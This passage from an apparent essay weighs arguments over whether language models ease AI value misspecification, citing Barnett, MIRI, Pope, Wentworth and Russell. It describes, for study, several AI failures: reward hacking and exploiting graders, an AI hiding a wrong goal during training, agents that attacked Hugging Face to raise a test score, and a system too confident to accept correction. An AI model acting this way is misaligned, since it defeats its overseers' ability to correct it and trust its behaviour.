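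Both arguments rest on premise 1, that the objective is only a proxy, and on the part of premise 3 about strong optimisation. Neither depends on how systems handle unfamiliar images, so CLIP's accuracy on sketches is weak evidence against them. Language models are more relevant because they seem to have learned much of what designers found impossible to write down.

### Using a model's judgement as the objective

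In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares warned that a superintelligent machine would act as programmed, and that its program might poorly match human intentions. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that language models had made this problem easier than MIRI's researchers expected.

Matthew Barnett distinguishes between a system that understands human values, an explicit function that people can use to evaluate outcomes, and a system that pursues the outcomes the function rates highly. He agrees that MIRI never doubted the first, and he doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about people. His argument is about the function. GPT-4 usually gives sensible answers to ethical questions and does what users mean rather than what they literally say, so developers could ask a later model whether an outcome is good and use its answers as an objective about as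 reliable as an ordinary person's judgement.

One of Yudkowsky's own stories illustrates the change. Someone wishes that their mother were far from the centre of a burning building, and a genie throws her out of it. Nobody could list every condition that a safe rescue must meet, but a language model can readily classify this outcome as bad.

Barnett's argument weakens premise 1 by offering a much better proxy. It weakens the argument for brittleness only if the model's judgement stays good on the outcomes that a strong optimiser finds. Barnett describes the goal as a function that "can be optimized safely", and he lists edge instantiation, where the highest-scoring outcome is often an extreme case nobody intended, as a separate difficulty. GPT-4's answers to ordinary questions show progress on the complexity of values but give little evidence of how it would judge such extremes. A language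 model that judges outcomes is also a learned reward, so it could be overoptimised like those Gao and colleagues tested.

Barnett replies that it is unreasonable to demand better than human moral judgement, since Yudkowsky's story requires only the judgements people would make themselves. This is a fair reading of the story. But people can misjudge outcomes that a system has selected to impress them, so human-level judgement may be enough for everyday use and still fail under strong optimisation.

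Some optimists similarly point out that image generators learn to draw faces without leaving out the nose, even though nobody can define a face completely. Critics answer that a search can still find images that aren't faces but that a face-recognition network scores highly. Both points are correct. A system that produces typical examples of good conduct only needs to have learned what those examples look like, while a system that maximises a score for good conduct also needs protection against errors in the score.

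Another objection to Barnett is that a short program could also dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answers what is good, and nobody would call that progress on alignment. Defenders of Barnett's view respond that a person on the telephone lacks context and is too slow to consult about every decision, whereas a language model can be part of the system and use the same information it does. This is a real advantage, and developers already use language models as graders. But models have learned to exploit such graders with stock phrases, so a convenient judge is not necessarily safe to optimise against.

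### Knowing what people value and acting on it

Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. He had always thought the hard part was making it prefer those things. Because human values are complex, there is more to get right, but a system could predict them accurately without preferring what people value. He compared progress on prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would be useful parts of a machine that nobody knows how to build.

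MIRI's research agenda, which Barnett quotes, makes the same distinction with an example from evolution. People understand that natural selection favoured sex because it leads to reproduction, and they use contraceptives anyway.

Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, gave a reason to expect a system's knowledge to improve without its preferences improving too. Reality "bites back" when a system has false beliefs, because its predictions fail. Good reasoning in one subject also tends to help in others. But a system can predict the motion of planets accurately without caring about human welfare.

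Bensinger's example is an AI that developers train to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe. Suppose its goal becomes calculating more digits of pi instead, but it believes that making diamonds for now is the best way to achieve this. It would behave in training exactly as a diamond maximiser would, so training wouldn't correct it.

The LessWrong contributor 1a3orn answered that a loss function can penalise bad conduct just as it penalises false statements. Developers could devote half the training examples to conduct. The corrections would also become finer with time, so that a model that first learned never to lie would later lose reward for telling the truth in the rare cases where a lie is justified.

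This answer works for conduct that occurs in training and that graders can recognise. Bensinger's example concerns conduct that appears only after training, so it is a version of premise 4, that nothing in training corrects the divergence outside familiar conditions. It also depends on the assumption that training is reasonably likely to produce a wrong goal from among all those that fit the training data.

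One argument for that assumption is that training may favour goals that are easy to describe using what a model already knows, and better knowledge makes every goal easier to describe, including the unwanted ones. Suppose a goal that takes k bits to describe has a weight of 2⁻ᵏ. If the intended goal takes 100 bits and a rival takes 90, the rival is favoured by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000 to 1. If a better model of the world reduces these to 20 and 10 bits, the odds stay the same because the difference is still 10 bits.

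The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured such description lengths in a real network. Pretraining might shorten the description of the intended goal more than those of its rivals. The experiments on characters make it plausible that either the intended goal or its rivals could benefit more, since fine-tuning seems to draw on features for helpful characters as well as malicious ones. When Tice and colleagues added stories of well-behaved AI to the pretraining data, models behaved better even in situations the stories did not cover. This is hard to explain if pretraining makes all goals equally easy to learn.

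Another critic of MIRI's position asked how anyone knows that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and has none of its own. If good behaviour never counts as evidence that a system cares, Yudkowsky's distinction between knowing and caring is very hard to test. Agents sometimes knowingly go beyond their tasks, as those that attacked Hugging Face did. That is behavioural evidence for the distinction, but the low cheating rates of the Claude 4.5 models suggest that training can also make a system act on what it knows.

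### Whether training can supply the right preferences

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose think developers have good tools for shaping an AI system's goals. Steven Byrnes (2023) reports in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* that they put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%, which they consider worth attention but not the world's dominant risk. Byrnes is much more pessimistic.

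One reason for such optimism is that developers can do things to an AI that no parent or employer can do to a person, and can experiment on it far more easily. Their methods of control should therefore improve faster than methods for controlling people ever have. Pope has also criticised comparisons with evolution. According to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*, he won a $50,000 essay prize in 2023 for arguing against the "sharp left turn", a scenario where an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new domains while its behaviour departs from human values. This would be goal misgeneralisation on a much larger scale than in the agent that ran past the coin.

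In *My objections to “We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Pope advised against rewarding AI systems for bad actions. This advice addresses premise 1 by making the reward more accurate, and premise 4 by including the right corrections in training. The evidence partly supports him, since better graders greatly reduced cheating in the experiments by Thaman and by Beigi and colleagues.

But developers can withhold reward only from actions they recognise as bad. In premise 2, they check the system under training conditions, and many of the flawed rewards in these experiments looked adequate until a system exploited them. One reader also objected that Pope assumes developers want an aligned system, when some might deliberately train a harmful one.

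John Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) describes one way a system could acquire good values even from poor rewards. It begins with a model trained only to predict. Such models often develop a simple internal representation of a tree, even though their training never specifies what a tree is. Wentworth thinks this happens because "tree" is a natural abstraction, a concept that summarises the features of an object that affect things far away from it. The exact position of each molecule in a tree doesn't affect a distant forest, but the kind of tree might. He gave a 70% chance that models would represent human values just as simply.

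Developers then train the model on human feedback, which records what people approve of. That differs from what they value. But the model already has a representation of human values, and it might use that to predict the feedback instead of learning how raters make mistakes. Wentworth put the chance that this would work at 10% to 20% if the representation existed. Multiplying the probabilities of the two steps gives 7% to 14%, close to his overall estimate of about 10%.

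He argues against premise 4 that what the model learned in pretraining would guide it where the feedback is wrong. For this to work, the feedback has to be good enough to point the model to human values but too noisy for it to learn the raters' errors. Wentworth says there may be no feedback that meets both conditions.

Suppose a model is trained on 1,000 comparisons. In 980 of them, the good answer is also the one that pleases the raters, but in the other 20 the raters prefer flattery. A model that learns to give good answers will match the raters' choices 98% of the time. It might keep that rule if it already has a concept of a good answer and would have to learn the raters' weaknesses from scratch. With more training, the remaining 2% would push it to learn them. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of levels was enough to change what an agent pursued, so a small advantage for flattery could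 also change what a model pursues, but away from good answers and toward pleasing the raters.

Wentworth expected deception to be the main failure, including deception by systems that developers select because they look well behaved. A reader pointed out that a deceptive system would also benefit from a good model of human values, because it needs to know what people want to see. A network that clearly represents human values may therefore be deceptive or not.

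### Causal confusion

Another argument against relying on scale concerns what a model learns about causes. Suppose that people who wear shorts buy ice cream on 90% of sunny days and 25% of cloudy ones, and that a model sees their clothes but not the weather. If a share s of the days on which people wear shorts is sunny, then

P(ice cream | shorts) = 0.90s + 0.25(1 − s).

The answer is 77% in a town where s is 80% and 38% in a town where s is 20%. A model trained on equal amounts of data from both towns, with nothing to identify which town each example came from, will predict 57.5% for everyone. That is the best single prediction for the combined data, but it is wrong in each town, and more data from the same two towns wouldn't change it.

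The mistake matters more when a model acts. If it infers that shorts cause people to buy ice cream, it may recommend handing out shorts. Proponents of the argument think that a model trained only to predict a fixed collection of text could make many such errors, and that its own actions would create the conditions that expose them. This would support premises 3 and 4. They think these errors are more likely to stop models from reasoning with human concepts than from becoming capable.

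Critics of the brittleness argument pointed to GPT-3, which solved mathematical word problems from a few examples without fine-tuning. This was remarkable robustness by the standards of deep learning in 2018, and the critics saw no reason why causal reasoning should be fundamentally different. People, too, learn most of their science from books rather than from their own experiments. Proponents of the argument replied that doing well on one set of problems does not show that a system can do mathematics reliably.

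Later tests support parts of both replies. Strong models coped with superficial changes to arithmetic problems but did much worse when they had to use a program's behavior to infer something hidden.

The formula for shorts applies when the cause is hidden and nothing else reveals it. Web text often reveals the cause, because a page about ice cream may also mention the weather or the town. Training on broad data can therefore let a model infer a cause that would otherwise be hidden. Post-training can also let a model act and see the results, whereas the original argument covered only fixed data. Its proponents recognised this and said the most important open question was how effective fine-tuning is. The argument is therefore stronger against pretraining alone than against current systems that also learn from interaction.

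### The claim that the failures have moved

A third position is that pretraining has reduced some failures, but others remain or have become more important. On this view, weaknesses have moved from natural to adversarial distribution shifts, from perceiving the world to choosing what to pursue in it, and from incompetent mistakes to competent ones.

The first part appeared in an online discussion about scaling. One participant pointed out that models trained on more data, such as CLIP, often had effective robustness on natural shifts. These models mostly did worse than expected on images altered to cause mistakes, and adversarial training helped much more there. The participant concluded that size alone would not solve the problem, and Howe and colleagues later found a similar result with language classifiers.

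A critic of Barnett's post argued that language models may not misread a wish as the genie did, but that more powerful optimisers need more exact objectives, so the same problem arises in another way. In agent training, for example, a language model can interpret a user's words sensibly while the training algorithm still optimises the reward exactly as its designers wrote it.

"Moved" can overstate the change. Suppose 90 of a system's 100 failures come from unfamiliar inputs and 10 from a faulty objective. If broad training removes 80 of the first group, the faulty objective's share of failures rises from 10% to 50%, even though it still causes 10 failures.

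The stronger claim, about competent error, is that capable systems can fail in ways that weaker ones couldn't. Examples include the traffic agents that Pan and colleagues studied and the agents that broke into Hugging Face. However, Hägele and colleagues found that failures became more erratic as models reasoned for longer, so not all the remaining failures come from competently pursuing a wrong goal.

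This position rejects much of premise 3 for ordinary inputs but keeps premise 1 and the part of premise 3 about strong optimisation. It assumes that handling ordinary inputs better does little to prevent exploitation of the objective. That assumption is too strong as a general rule, because the larger reward models that Gao and colleagues tested withstood more optimisation. Broader pretraining might help in the same way, but their experiments didn't test this.

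*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, an answer to Yudkowsky and Soares, questions how much worst-case robustness a safe system needs. It argues that an AI's motives may be quite unlike a person's, provided that it behaves safely on the dangerous inputs it actually meets. Image models, for example, can make strange mistakes and still be reliable enough for their work. This challenges premise 3 by limiting the conditions under which a system must behave safely. The essay concedes that it doesn't address every worry, such as the possibility that a system will obey a prohibition but find the nearest harmful plan that the prohibition doesn't cover. That worry is serious because a system that searches for plans partly determines which situations it will meet.

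### Keeping the objective uncertain

Russell's alternative to a fixed objective is a machine that tries to satisfy human preferences, starts out uncertain about what they are, and learns about them from human behaviour. He helped develop the robot that avoided lava.

Uncertainty about what people want gives a machine a reason to ask before acting. Suppose an action earns 10 points if people want it and loses 100 if they don't, while asking takes away 1 point and lets people stop a bad action. If there is a 90% chance that people want the action, acting at once earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 on average. Asking first earns 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, so the machine asks.

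If the machine becomes 99.5% confident, acting is worth 9.45 and asking 8.95, so it stops asking. This is sensible if its confidence is justified. But it may have inferred preferences from behaviour using a mistaken rule, such as that people always choose what they want. It could then become very confident in the wrong answer and expect no benefit from being corrected. MIRI calls this the problem of fully updated deference. A MIRI page quoted by Barnett reported in 2017 that every formal proposal for a rule for inferring people's true values from evidence had quickly failed.

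The proposal helps most with premise 4, because the machine can continue to learn in use, and with premise 3, because uncertainty makes it cautious in unfamiliar conditions. It doesn't remove premise 1. The reward is no longer fixed, but the rule for interpreting human behaviour usually is, and that rule may be wrong. Pretraining could complement the proposal by giving a machine better initial beliefs about what people value, but those beliefs might make it confident too soon.

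### How the positions have changed

Neither side has given up its main conclusion, but several participants have narrowed their claims. Soares has accepted that one possible support for MIRI's argument, the idea that humanity would be completely foreign to an AI, does not apply to language models. Bensinger has said that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to become so good with language so early. In a later comment on his essay, Wentworth was fairly confident that the things people value are natural abstractions but much less confident that human values themselves are.

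Yudkowsky and Soares restated their case in a book in 2025. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) replied in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that people who worry about AI safety share no standard argument, though the book came closer to providing one than earlier writings had. They also said it offered too little empirical evidence. This criticism has some force, because an AI that behaves well until it has the power to misbehave would pass almost any test before then. It applies less to reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation, which researchers can produce and measure.

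In the discussion that followed the book, Harms agreed in *Max Harms's Shortform* that the sheer number of possible values is not a good argument by itself. Most directions in which someone could fire a gun miss the target, but that reveals little about whether a person who is aiming will miss. For the argument to work, developers' pressure towards good goals must also be weak. This version of MIRI's position is easier to test, since experiments can vary the training pressure and measure what a system pursues in new conditions.

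Barnett's original post predicted that AI systems in the near future would not fail dramatically at tasks like the one in the film *Fantasia*, where Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. In 2024 he said that he had worded the post carelessly but still held its main view. He restated that view as a claim that older thought experiments, in which an AI follows an instruction to a disastrous extreme, don't describe how language models usually behave.

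The prediction has held up well for ordinary requests. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are a partial exception. They went to extreme lengths for a test score, as the broom did to fill the cauldron, but they had not misread their instructions.
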